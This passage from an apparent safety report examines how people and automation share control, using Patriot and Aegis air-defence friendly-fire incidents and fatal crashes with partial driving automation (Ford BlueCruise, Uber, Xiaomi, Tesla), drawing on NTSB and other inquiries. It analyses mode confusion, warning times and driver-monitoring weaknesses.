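Patriot worked as designed, much like the Turkish Airlines autothrottle that acted on a false height. A fault elsewhere left Patriot without correct information, and a poor specification allowed it to produce a dangerous result from the remaining data.

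The board estimated that the crew had about one minute to decide, while *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than 10 seconds. The two figures may be measured from different moments. The board believed that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But if the target had been a real missile, waiting could have killed them, and the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

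A separate US Central Command investigation found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and had followed procedures and the rules of engagement, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The investigation found no negligence, and nobody was disciplined.

The crew probably authorised this launch themselves. The British summary says they launched the missile, and Kahn and colleagues say that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong target. If that happened here, requiring a person to approve each launch gave the Tornado little protection, because that person had almost no information beyond the computer's classification and an unanswered signal.

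### Rare errors among many aircraft

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, pointed out how few of the objects in the sky were enemy missiles. In 30 days of war, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles. American Patriot units fired in 11 engagements altogether, and the other two were against friendly aircraft. This gives two very different error rates:

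*friendly sorties that Patriot units shot down = 2 / 41,000 ≈ 0.005%*

*Patriot engagements that hit friendly aircraft = 2 / 11 ≈ 18%*

Because real missiles are so rare, a target that the system declares hostile may have a substantial chance of being friendly, even when the crew has seen thousands of friendly aircraft pass safely and has good reason to think the system reliable. Two losses are too few to estimate that chance precisely, but they show that trusting every classification was unsafe.

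The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, but concluded that its largely automatic operation, which would suit a heavy missile attack, was poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft. It recommended giving operators more control, providing safe return corridors for aircraft, and repairing the encrypted IFF, which had already performed badly in many training exercises. Two days after the Tornado was lost, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot fired on the battery, but nobody was hurt.

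### The F/A-18 and the second look

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders apparently wanted a second look at each target before the system fired. Hawley writes that units therefore put their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April 2003, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying a US Navy F/A-18 back to the carrier Kitty Hawk when the Patriot system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. *Machine Failing* explains that Patriot radars operating close together and following the same aircraft could produce such "ghost tracks".

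The tactical director, who supervised the batteries from the battalion's command post, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. This type of Patriot missile searches with its own seeker as it nears its target. There was no ballistic missile to find, but White's aircraft was nearby, and the missile hit it and killed him.

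The same kind of comparison that Rushby made for the MD-88 autopilot shows where the director's belief parted from the machine. In a simplified model of Hawley's account, the rule for firing is:

*system fires = mode is automatic, and a launcher is ready, and a track is classified as a ballistic missile*

| Event | Mode | Launchers | Ballistic missile track | Director expects a launch | System will fire |
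|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units adopt the second look | Automatic | Standby | No | No | No |
| False track appears | Automatic | Standby | Yes | No | No |
| Director orders launchers to ready | Automatic | Ready | Yes | No | **Yes** |

The director's error was an example of mode confusion. He either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure, so he thought he still had a decision to make. Like the Asiana pilot, he changed what the automation would do without realising it.

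The safety measure created this confusion by changing what an order meant. Bringing a launcher to ready sounds like a preparation, but when a target was on the screen, it was the order to fire. The measure did not put White in more danger than the earlier arrangement would have, because launchers already at ready could have fired at the false track without any order. Standby held the missiles back, but the director ended the second look without realising it.

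Semi-automatic mode would have given commanders a real chance to reconsider before firing, but it offered too little support against ballistic missiles. Requiring a separate authorisation once the launchers were ready would have been a better compromise, as would warning the director that readying a launcher would cause it to fire at a particular track. Either measure would have used some of the few seconds available against a real missile.

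### The disputed reprimand

An Army board of inquiry recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the missile. It held that there was enough evidence after the launch to show the engagement was a mistake. Hawley calls this an obvious case of hindsight bias. He argues that the crews in both losses did what the Army had trained them to do, and doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had engaged an F/A-18.

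Central Command's inquiry was also critical. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that the inquiry found violations of standard launch procedures, but that the published summary gave no more detail. According to a December 2004 article by Thomas Ricks, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, the summary appeared more than 20 months after White's death because the head of Central Command had asked for a review of the findings.

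The summary does not list the procedures the soldiers broke, so readers cannot tell whether following them would have saved White. The reprimand is also hard to judge without a second-by-second record of the missile's flight. It would be fair if the director had a usable sign of the mistake and enough time to act on it before impact. Hawley has the better argument about the launch itself, because an officer who does not know he is ordering a launch cannot reconsider it. But Hawley had criticised the Army's use of automatic mode for years, so he was not a neutral judge of who was to blame.

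### Hawley's warning

After the 1991 war, Hawley urged the people who developed Patriot and its training to be cautious about automatic mode, but he says he "got nowhere". He made the same argument in an unpublished paper in 1992, and 12 years later he gave a copy to the officer who had led the Army's inquiry. A senior technical specialist on that inquiry then told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in the 2003 war.

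That story comes from Hawley himself, and the version published in 2005 discusses the 2003 losses, so it cannot show exactly what he wrote in 1992. *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense*, which Hawley completed for the Army in 1993 and which appeared in 1994, provides firmer evidence. It names Patriot as a weapon whose operators had become supervisors, and warns that such operators may be slow to notice an abnormal situation, take too long to decide what to do, or lose the skill to do it.

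This is Bainbridge's argument applied to air defence. It gives reason to expect this kind of failure, but it cannot be used to predict a specific event, such as an order to ready the launchers. Hawley acknowledges the same limit in his field, which he says is good at predicting kinds of error but bad at predicting when they will occur and how many there will be.

The Army also knew from operational tests that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but it assumed that operators would compensate. Hawley found that nobody had tested this assumption. After 1991 the Army cut training and staffed Patriot crews with less experienced people. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing according to which Patriot's officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and some of the skills they needed for situation awareness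 had "atrophied". So these skills faded partly because the Army had stopped teaching them, not only because automation had taken over the work.

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory how crews could be vigilant at the right moment when their work was "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Laboratory research suggests that no amount of discipline would make crews reliably vigilant at that moment. Hawley's team reported that the problem stemmed from decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier.

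### What changed after 2003

The Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, responded first. After White's death it forbade them to fire, even in self-defence, unless its controllers specifically authorised a launch. This protected aircraft, but there is often too little time to get permission when a ballistic missile is approaching. In Hawley's view, the order took Patriot out of the fight, and the coalition was lucky that Iraq fired no more missiles at it.

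The Army's reforms took longer. The Army increased oversight of decisions to fire, trained crews on situations like those of 2003 and taught them to question the system's classifications. It also tried a fire coordination centre, a larger team at battalion level that would decide when to fire, because it no longer thought two people in a van could make that decision.

In 2006 the Army tested this centre together with new software. Hawley, whose team took part, reports that mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent". The result shows that adding people and software had not solved the problem, but not how well the changes would work with a properly trained crew, because the test unit had not reached the required standard of training. In 2017 Hawley wrote that similar incidents still happened in tests, especially when events did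 not follow the script, and that soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became proficient.

Explanations of the 2003 losses differ over what to fix first. Hawley stresses expertise and says an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. *Machine Failing* puts more weight on procurement, in which contractors settle the design before soldiers have a proper chance to try it. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) studied 28 air-defence systems and argue that speed and complexity have already made human control meaningless in some situations. They would require operators to understand how the system chooses targets, to know what is happening around them, and to be able to question the system's decisions. The US military already required human control over such weapons in 2003, but Hawley says it had never clearly defined the term.

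The two losses call for different remedies. The tactical director could have withheld his order if he had known one fact about the mode, so better training or a clearer display might well have saved White. The crew that shot down the Tornado needed information that their battery did not have. Training might have made them more doubtful, but narrower criteria and working IFF would have spared them the decision.

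Removing the automatic mode would also be unsafe. Hawley still thinks it is necessary against a large missile attack, because operators who insisted on approving every launch could be overwhelmed.

### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian vessels in the Strait of Hormuz when the airliner Iran Air flight 655 appeared on its radar. The crew took it for an F-14 fighter. About four minutes later they decided to fire, and two missiles destroyed the aircraft, killing all 290 people on board.

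Aegis had recorded the airliner climbing, as a commercial flight would after take-off, but the crew reported it descending towards the ship, as an attacker might. According to *Machine Failing*, the official inquiry (the Fogarty report) concluded that Aegis had given the crew accurate data. That inquiry and later congressional hearings mainly blamed human error under stress. One theory was "scenario fulfillment", in which people unconsciously distort the evidence to fit the event they expect. The crew had reason to expect an attack. Kahn and colleagues note that intelligence reports had warned of one that weekend, and that an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, a year earlier.

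The display made the mistake easier to make because it showed the aircraft's altitude but not whether it was rising or falling. Operators had to work that out in the middle of a battle by comparing readings taken at different times, in their heads or on paper. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had used earlier systems at sea during the Vietnam War, had asked for a rate-of-change indicator in the 1970s. He recalls "literally screaming" at his boss about it, without success.

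The clue that an aircraft was climbing could be small. For example, a hypothetical aircraft climbing at 1,500 ft per minute gains 250 ft in ten seconds, so its altitude might change from 9,000 to 9,250 ft between two glances. If it is approaching the ship at 360 knots, its distance falls by one nautical mile in the same time. One theory is that a crew member mistook the falling distance for a falling altitude.

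Another possible explanation is that the crew looked up a track number that Aegis had reassigned to a different aircraft. The airliner was first labelled 4474. USS Sides, which was operating with the Vincennes, had entered the same aircraft as 4131, and Aegis may have automatically adopted that number and given 4474 to an American aircraft landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. When the crew then asked about 4474, they would have received accurate data about the American aircraft, which was descending. No alert marked the change of number, so they would have had little reason to suspect it. Captain Kristen Ann Dotterway, who reconstructed this sequence, blames the poor interface between Aegis and its operators. Her reconstruction is not certain, but it would explain why several people made the same mistake.

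The crew's weaknesses also mattered. Newsweek reported that the officer directing the ship's weapons was uncomfortable with computers and used his screen to hold sticky notes. If so, a better display alone might not have helped him.

On the Vincennes, people were responsible throughout for identifying the aircraft and deciding to fire, so Aegis did not hand anything over to them. The accident is still relevant to late handovers because it shows how long people can take to understand a situation. The computer held the correct answer, but the crew could not find it in four minutes. Norman's fuel-leak crew had the same difficulty with a control wheel that was turning in front of them.

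The inquiry paid little attention to how the display came to be so poor. *Machine Failing* counts more than 70 references to the ship's captain in the 153-page Fogarty report and none to RCA. It suggests that military boards, usually staffed by operators, prefer not to implicate senior procurement officials. A report by the General Accounting Office, which audits US government programmes, criticised the testing of Aegis, including tests in which crews could work out roughly when and from where a threat would come. The interviews for that report took place before the accident, so hindsight could not have influenced them.

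### Army and Navy practice

Patriot and Aegis can both fire without an order, so Kahn and colleagues use them to compare how the Army and the Navy manage similar machines. In 2003 the Army preferred automatic mode, relied on small crews and trained them in what its own inquiry called "rote drills". The Navy assigned several qualified officers and sailors to identify a track, and they could do it by hand even when Aegis was in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that IFF might be faulty and advised sending as many aircraft as possible to look at an unidentified contact.

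But under the same manual, crews were to assume a contact was an enemy if time was short and it gave no correct IFF reply. The Navy's scepticism therefore depended on having time. A Navy crew following that rule might well have fired on the Tornado too.

Kahn and colleagues conclude that the Army relied more on the machine and the Navy more on people, and that neither approach prevented disaster. The evidence cannot show which approach is safer, because each service had only a few such accidents and nobody has counted the friendly aircraft that either approach saved. The services' tasks also differ, since a ballistic missile leaves less time for human judgement than most aircraft do.

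The accidents show that telling operators to trust the machine less is poor general advice. The crew that shot down the Tornado accepted the machine's wrong classification of the aircraft, whereas the crew of the Vincennes reported the opposite of what the machine had correctly recorded. Both crews needed a quick way to check a specific claim, such as an arrow showing whether an aircraft is climbing or a display of the evidence behind a classification.

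The Army's fire coordination centre resembled the combat information centre of an Aegis cruiser. A larger team can bring in more information, which the isolated battery that shot down the Tornado badly needed. But the Vincennes had such a centre, and its staff still passed on the same false report and acted on it.

### Gettysburg and Kuwait

On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 from the carrier it was escorting, the USS Harry S. Truman. The ships were operating against Houthi forces in Yemen, who had fired dozens of missiles at the Navy in the preceding months. Both airmen survived. In December 2025 the Navy released its findings on the shootdown and three other mishaps during the carrier's deployment (The War Zone, *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*).

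The investigation found that a friendly jet had been mistaken for an anti-ship cruise missile. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* reports that the supposed missile then appeared as a friendly "blue" track and a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." Word spread that the ship might be firing at its own side, but the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire or break off the engagement until almost five minutes after the first report of possible friendly fire.

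The five-minute delay is good evidence that people can be slow to stop an engagement even after an unmistakable sign that they should. It probably does not explain the loss of the aircraft, since a missile at such ranges reaches its target in far less than five minutes. The Gettysburg's identification equipment was also faulty and partly to blame, so this is not a clean case of automation working as designed. The delay shows a failure of command more clearly than a late handover.

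In March 2026 Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15E fighters. Automation has not been shown to have contributed, so the incident is not yet evidence about handovers.

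## Road crashes with driving automation engaged

Patriot crews in automatic mode had to stop a machine from acting, but drivers who use partial automation more often face a car that fails to act, for example because it has not detected a vehicle stopped ahead. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes two such cases, eight days apart in 2024. Both involved a Ford Mustang Mach-E in the hands-free mode of BlueCruise, Ford's partial driving automation. Each car hit a stationary vehicle at more than 70 mph (113 km/h), and neither the driver nor the car braked or steered before impact.

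### San Antonio

On the evening of 24 February 2024, a man was driving home to Houston on a three-lane motorway, following directions on the car's central screen to a charging station. A Honda had stopped in the middle lane. Investigators could not find out why it had stopped, but its driver, who died in the crash, had a blood alcohol level about four times the legal limit.

| Time before impact | What happened |
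|---|---|
| 29 s | Car alerts the driver that he is looking away from the road |
| About 12 s | Honda comes into his line of sight, about 400 m ahead |
| 8 s | Car alerts him again for looking away |
| Last 5 s | He looks at the screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 s, and at the road for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 s |
| 0 s | Car hits the Honda at 74.7 mph (120 km/h) |

This was an assumed handover. Both alerts were about the driver's eyes, and the car gave no recorded warning about the Honda. He later told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all."

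The road was straight and lit, and another driver had swerved around the Honda a few seconds earlier. NTSB concluded that the Ford driver had enough time to recognise the hazard and begin to avoid it. But a stopped car 400 m away looks much like a moving one, so he did not have a usable sign for the full 12 seconds. The main clue was the growth of the Honda's image as he approached:

*rate of growth = width × closing speed / distance²*

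Crash reconstructions often assume that a driver notices closing on a car ahead once its angular width grows by about 0.003 radians per second. By that threshold, a car 1.75 m wide becomes noticeable at about 140 m, which at this speed is 4.2 s before impact. A driver who took 2.5 s to respond and then braked at 7 m/s² would still have hit the Honda, but at about 18 m/s (41 mph). The Honda's hazard lights may have been flashing, which would have warned the driver earlier, and swerving needed less room than stopping.

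An attentive driver would therefore have had a good chance of steering around the Honda, and even braking late could have saved a life. The NTSB cites a study that estimated the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision to be about 76% at 74 mph and below 1% at 39 mph.

### Philadelphia

The second crash happened at 3:16 a.m. on 3 March, in a motorway work zone with a 45 mph limit. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Ford hit the Elantra at 72.4 mph, and the drivers of both stopped cars died.

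The NTSB estimated that the Ford driver's blood alcohol was between 0.14 and 0.19 g/dL at the time of the crash, about twice the legal limit of 0.08. She also tested positive for the active compound in cannabis. A photograph taken by the car's camera two seconds before impact shows her holding what looks like a phone at the top of the steering wheel. The investigators blamed her failure to respond on impairment, probable phone use and over-reliance on the automation, and found that her speed had contributed to the crash.

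Her speed also left her less time to react. The road curved, and the Elantra was visible from about 160 m. At 71 mph she would have covered that distance in 5 s, and the car needed 2.3 s of that for hard braking, which left her 2.8 s to react. At 45 mph she would have had 6.5 s to react. She may have had less time in both cases, because a car ahead of her may have hidden the stopped vehicles until it swerved around them.

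This crash was another assumed handover, but it is weaker evidence against the automation because drunk drivers also hit stopped vehicles in ordinary cars. About 30% of US traffic deaths involve an alcohol-impaired driver. One crash cannot show whether BlueCruise made this driver more dangerous, but the car did steer for someone unfit to supervise it. Its monitoring camera was designed to detect distraction but not impairment, and a separate drowsiness detector worked only when the driver was steering.

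### Why the cars did not brake

A car's radar detects moving vehicles well, but it also receives reflections from signs, overpasses and bridge supports. Braking hard for all of these would endanger the traffic behind. Ford therefore designed its adaptive cruise control, which adjusts speed to the traffic ahead, not to slow for stationary vehicles when the car is travelling above 65 mph. A vehicle counts as stationary if the sensors have never detected it moving.

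Automatic emergency braking is a separate system that should act when the driver does not. On the Mach-E, it would brake only when combined camera and radar data gave the highest of six confidence levels. In Philadelphia, the sensors were still tracking the swerving car 1.8 s before impact. They detected the Elantra only 0.4 s before impact, at the lowest confidence level, and the camera never registered a threat. The software requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 s, but investigators could not tell whether the driver received it. The San Antonio car did not save the equivalent data, but other records show that it never requested emergency braking.

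Ford told investigators that it did not expect current systems to recognise a stationary vehicle with enough confidence at high speed and at night. The safety tests of the time also used lower speeds. US government tests with a stopped vehicle went up to 45 mph for warnings and 25 mph for braking, and Euro NCAP, the European safety-rating programme, tested up to about 50 mph. The NTSB concluded that both crashes were probably beyond what the systems could do.

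The cars seem to have worked as designed. Ford allowed hands-free driving up to 80 mph, even though the cruise control did not respond to stopped vehicles between 65 and 80 mph. Ford warned in the owner's manual that cruise control was not a collision-avoidance system, but did not mention the 65 mph threshold there. Ford had a good reason to avoid false braking, but that does not explain why it allowed hands-free driving at speeds where the car was least able to respond.

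From September 2029, a US rule will narrow the gap by requiring most new cars to avoid stationary vehicles at speeds up to 62 mph, including at night, and to at least apply the brakes at speeds up to 90 mph. The investigators calculated that a car travelling at 74 mph would hit the obstacle at about 39 mph if it began braking at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph.

### How the car measured attention

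A camera on the Mach-E's steering column tracked the driver's gaze, and the car issued an alert if the driver looked away for five seconds without a break. But the timer restarted whenever the camera detected that the driver had looked at the road for at least 0.2 s. In principle, a driver could repeatedly look away for 4.9 s and glance up for 0.2 s, spending 96% of the time looking away without an alert. In San Antonio, the driver looked away for four of the last five seconds before the crash, yet the system classified him as attentive, with medium to high confidence.

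In the Philadelphia crash, the camera recorded the driver as looking through the windscreen for the last five seconds before impact. To check this, investigators put another person in the same position and asked him to look at a phone held at the top of the wheel. The system consistently recorded him as looking at the road, because the camera could not see the phone.

Euro NCAP's current standard is stricter. To earn top marks, a car must warn drivers when they look away from the road for three seconds, and also when shorter glances away add up to 10 seconds within a 30-second period. Only a two-second look at the road resets the count. The San Antonio driver had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds before the crash, so he would have exceeded the 10-second limit.

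But another alert might not have saved the Honda driver. The Ford driver had already received an alert eight seconds before impact and was looking at the screen again within three seconds. If he had kept his eyes on the road after that, he would probably have seen the Honda in time to steer around it. An inattention alert prompts drivers to look up but gives them no reason to think they are in danger at that moment.

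The NTSB asked Ford to count accumulated short glances away from the road, to distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone in front of it, and to alert drivers sooner. Drivers could turn off emergency braking, so the NTSB also asked Ford to keep it on whenever BlueCruise is in use. It also asked Ford to limit speeding. Ford's speed-limit feature was optional and let drivers set a speed up to 20 mph over the limit, so even if the Philadelphia driver had used it, she could have approached the stopped cars at 65 mph.

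The board asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, to require similar driver monitoring on all new cars with partial automation. It wanted these cars to record what the automation was doing and to notify the manufacturer after serious crashes. Ford had learned of the San Antonio crash from an online forum two weeks later, and of the Philadelphia crash from the investigators after a month. The board also asked the Department of Transportation for guidelines that include maximum speeds for partial automation. None of these recommendations is binding.

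### Tempe

An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, although it had detected her well before impact. The car, a Volvo, ran experimental software that did all the driving on a mapped route while an operator in the driver's seat watched for mistakes. The pedestrian was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night, away from any crosswalk. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software did.

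| Time before impact | Classification | What the software predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | Detects her, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 s | Unknown object | Treats her as stationary |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Treats her as stationary, then as traffic moving along the next lane |
| 3.8–2.7 s | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between the same two predictions |
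| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Treats her as stationary, then as moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | Unknown object | Places her partly in the car's path and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | Places her fully in the car's path, with no room left to steer around her |
| 0.2 s | Bicycle | Sounds an alert and begins to slow gently |
| 0 s | | Car hits her at 39 mph |

The software predicted an object's path partly from its previous positions, but it discarded those positions whenever it changed the object's classification. It therefore kept losing the evidence that the woman was steadily crossing the road. By default, it also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. It could have predicted her crossing from her movement if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one.

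When the software detected an emergency, 1.2 s before impact, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because of false alarms, to give the software time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over. The operator received no alert when the delay began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, rather than braking hard to reduce the force of the impact.

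At the start of the delay the car was about 22 m from the pedestrian, too close to stop. Braking immediately at 7 m/s² would still have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to about 17 mph (8 m/s). This estimate slightly overstates the benefit, because brakes take time to build up force. The Volvo had its own collision warning and emergency braking, but Uber switched both off whenever its software was driving.

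The operator was streaming a television programme on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the car hit the pedestrian, looked up about one second before impact, and began to steer 0.02 s before impact. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It also criticised Uber for rarely checking recordings of its operators and for removing the second employee who had ridden in each car.

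In the Tempe crash, the handover was at first assumed and was announced only when it was too late. Uber relied on the operator to notice the emergency during one second without an alert, and the alert then came 0.2 s before impact. At that speed the car needed about 1.3 s for hard braking, not counting the operator's reaction time, so there was no longer enough time to brake when the alert sounded.

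Unlike the two Fords, this car had enough information to warn its operator earlier. An alert at the first detection would have left her about four seconds to respond, but alerting operators to every unexplained object near the road would have produced many false alarms. A better remedy was to improve the predictions and let the car brake. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's previous positions when its classification changed, and to brake even when braking could only reduce the impact. Uber also put a second operator back in the car and made Volvo's safety systems available during tests.

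### The Xiaomi crash

On 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 electric car hit a concrete barrier at a motorway construction site near Tongling, in eastern China, killing three university students. Its partial automation, which could follow a navigation route on motorways, was driving at 116 km/h. Construction had closed the car's side of the road and diverted traffic across the central reservation. Xiaomi published this sequence from the car's log three days later.

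| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 22:36:48 | Car warns the driver to hold the steering wheel |
| 22:44:24 | Car warns of an obstacle ahead and begins to slow |
| 22:44:25 | Driver takes over, turning the wheel and braking |
| 22:44:26–28 | Car hits the barrier, after a last confirmed speed of about 97 km/h |

In this announced handover, the driver took over about one second after the warning and hit the barrier one to three seconds later. These times are approximate because they were recorded only to the second. The takeover was much faster than the 2.7 s average in the studies that Liang and colleagues reviewed, so a slow response cannot explain this crash.

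The car in this case was travelling at 116 km/h, or 32 m/s, the same speed as in the earlier example. A warning three seconds before impact left a time budget of only 0.7 s. At 80 km/h, with the warning at the same distance, the driver would have had 2.8 s. A lower speed increases the time budget because the car takes longer to reach the obstacle and needs less distance to stop.

The driver also pressed the brake pedal only part of the way, first by 31% and then by 38%, according to the log. Harder braking would have reduced the speed of the impact, but the driver had about a second to understand an unfamiliar road layout at night and was trying to steer at the same time. Xiaomi said the emergency braking on this version of the car did not respond to obstacles such as cones and water-filled barriers, so the driver could not rely on it to supply the rest of the braking.

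The manufacturer selected and published these entries. They support the conclusion, unfavourable to the company, that the warning came very late, but they cannot show when an attentive driver could first have seen the closure.

In April 2025, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology told carmakers not to exaggerate what their driver-assistance systems could do, and tightened its control over software updates. In September it proposed a mandatory safety standard that would require these systems to monitor drivers' hands and eyes. The same month, Xiaomi recalled nearly 117,000 SU7s to update their software, because the motorway assistance might not adequately recognise, warn of or handle some unusual situations. The recall is the most relevant of these measures to this crash, because the driver responded to the warning almost at once and mainly needed an earlier one.

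### Tesla's Autopilot

In 2021 NHTSA began investigating Autopilot, Tesla's partial driving automation, after several crashes into parked emergency vehicles. A year later it reported on 16 crashes involving emergency or road-maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than one second before the first impact. In the crashes with video, the driver could have seen the scene ahead for an average of eight seconds before impact.

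Driving software may disengage when it can no longer avoid a collision, so the timing alone does not support some critics' conclusion that Autopilot switched itself off to let Tesla deny it had been in use. Switching off just before impact would also not keep a crash out of federal records. Under NHTSA's reporting order, which took effect in 2021, manufacturers must report a serious crash if partial automation was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it.

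The finding matters more as evidence of how little time the driver had. At motorway speed, a driver who gets control back less than a second before impact can do almost nothing. For most of the approach, these were assumed handovers, in which the driver had to notice that the car was not slowing down.

NHTSA had more detailed data on 11 of the crashes, and in those, no driver took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact. Most of these drivers had passed the car's engagement checks, which detected force on the steering wheel. A driver could therefore pass the checks by resting a hand on the wheel without watching the road.

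When NHTSA closed its Autopilot investigation in April 2024, it had counted 467 crashes, at least 13 of them fatal. In 211 of them, a Tesla hit something in its path although an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its severity. The agency blamed a mismatch between weak checks on the driver and a system that could operate in many conditions. The 211 crashes support blaming both inattentive drivers and a design that so often failed to keep them attentive. Crash counts alone cannot show whether Autopilot is more dangerous than ordinary driving. That requires comparing crash rates across fleets.

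Tesla had already recalled about two million cars in December 2023. A software update made the alerts more prominent, added checks on the driver and suspended Autopilot's steering for people who repeatedly failed to pay attention. NHTSA closed its investigation and, on the same day, opened another into whether the update was enough. Updated cars had continued to crash, and drivers had to opt in to part of the update and could later reverse it.

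The continued crashes are weak evidence that the recall failed, since no update could prevent all of them. A clearer flaw is that part of the update was optional, and the drivers who most need stricter supervision may be the least likely to choose it.

### Missing warnings in poor visibility

NHTSA is also investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a more capable partial automation system that works on city streets as well as motorways. The inquiry began in October 2024 after four crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian, in conditions such as sun glare, fog and dust. Emirates 24/7's *US opens probe of fatal Tesla Model 3 crash into Texas home* reports that the agency escalated the inquiry in March 2026. It now covers 3.2 million cars and could lead to a recall.

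The system may fail to detect poor visibility, which results in an assumed handover, or detect it without warning the driver, which results in a silent handover. A better warning could fix the silent handover. Poor visibility makes both kinds more dangerous because fog or glare can also make the driver see the hazard later.

Two other Tesla crashes raise the opposite concern, that a car may stop where it should keep moving. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two cars that had stopped in live motorway lanes in Florida and Arizona in October 2025. Lorries or other large vehicles hit them, and both Tesla drivers died. Tesla's reports to NHTSA confirm that driver assistance was engaged, but the company withheld its descriptions of the crashes as confidential business information.

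An automatic fallback after the driver stopped responding could explain a stop, but so could a false detection or something the driver did. Without the missing descriptions, nobody outside the company and the regulator can tell whether either crash involved a handover. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes further cases with the same problem.

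### Warning times and remedies

The well-documented crashes differ mainly in how much the car had detected, and how early.

| Crash | Earliest known sign of the hazard | Warning about the hazard, before impact | Handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Antonio | Honda in view for about 12 s | None recorded | Assumed |
| Philadelphia | Elantra in view for up to about 5 s | Requested in the last 0.2 s, perhaps never given | Assumed |
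| Tempe | Detected by the car 5.6 s before impact | 0.2 s | Assumed, then announced |
| Tongling | Not known | About 2 to 4 s | Announced |
| 16 Autopilot crashes | Scene in view for 8 s on average | Autopilot disengaged less than 1 s before, on average | Assumed until the last second |

None of these cases was clearly a silent handover. That may partly reflect which crashes investigators choose to study. If a car stops steering without alerting the driver and drifts out of its lane, the crash may look like an ordinary loss of control, especially if the car does not record the state of its automation.

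The car in San Antonio had not detected that the driver needed to take over, so a louder takeover request would have had no effect. Better sensors, a lower maximum speed or more effective supervision of the driver could each have helped.

Manufacturers can reasonably reply that these drivers had agreed to watch the road, and that most of them could have seen the danger. The argument is strong for the San Antonio and Philadelphia crashes, where the drivers ignored clear instructions. But Ford and Tesla had both installed systems to check whether drivers were watching, so they expected that some would not be. If a manufacturer relies on such a check, the check has to detect inattention even when a driver glances up briefly or rests a hand on the wheel.

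### A driver's account in Texas

On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house at more than 70 mph, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told police he had been using Full Self-Driving. It sounded as if the automation had failed and left him too little time to take over.

NTSB's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), confirms that he had engaged the system, but says the car's data show he then overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026) describes the car speeding down the street moments later.

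On this evidence, the driver took control of the speed by pressing the accelerator, whether or not he meant to, and the automation did not hand control to him. He had engaged the system, so he may have been sincere when he said it was on. Like the Asiana pilot, he may not have understood the effect of his action. He may have mistaken the accelerator for the brake, or pressed it deliberately. The preliminary report does not explain why he pressed it or give a probable cause.

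The pedal data make it likely that the driver caused the crash, but the board had not yet reached that conclusion. The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* says in its summary that the investigators had.

Drivers' accounts were also unreliable in the BlueCruise crashes. The San Antonio driver said he had definitely been paying attention, and the Philadelphia driver thought she had been going no faster than 64 mph. Vehicle data can correct such mistakes, but investigators have to know how the car produced the data. The San Antonio car also recorded its driver as attentive, and only the log of his individual glances showed that he was not.

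## Experiments on monitoring and taking back control

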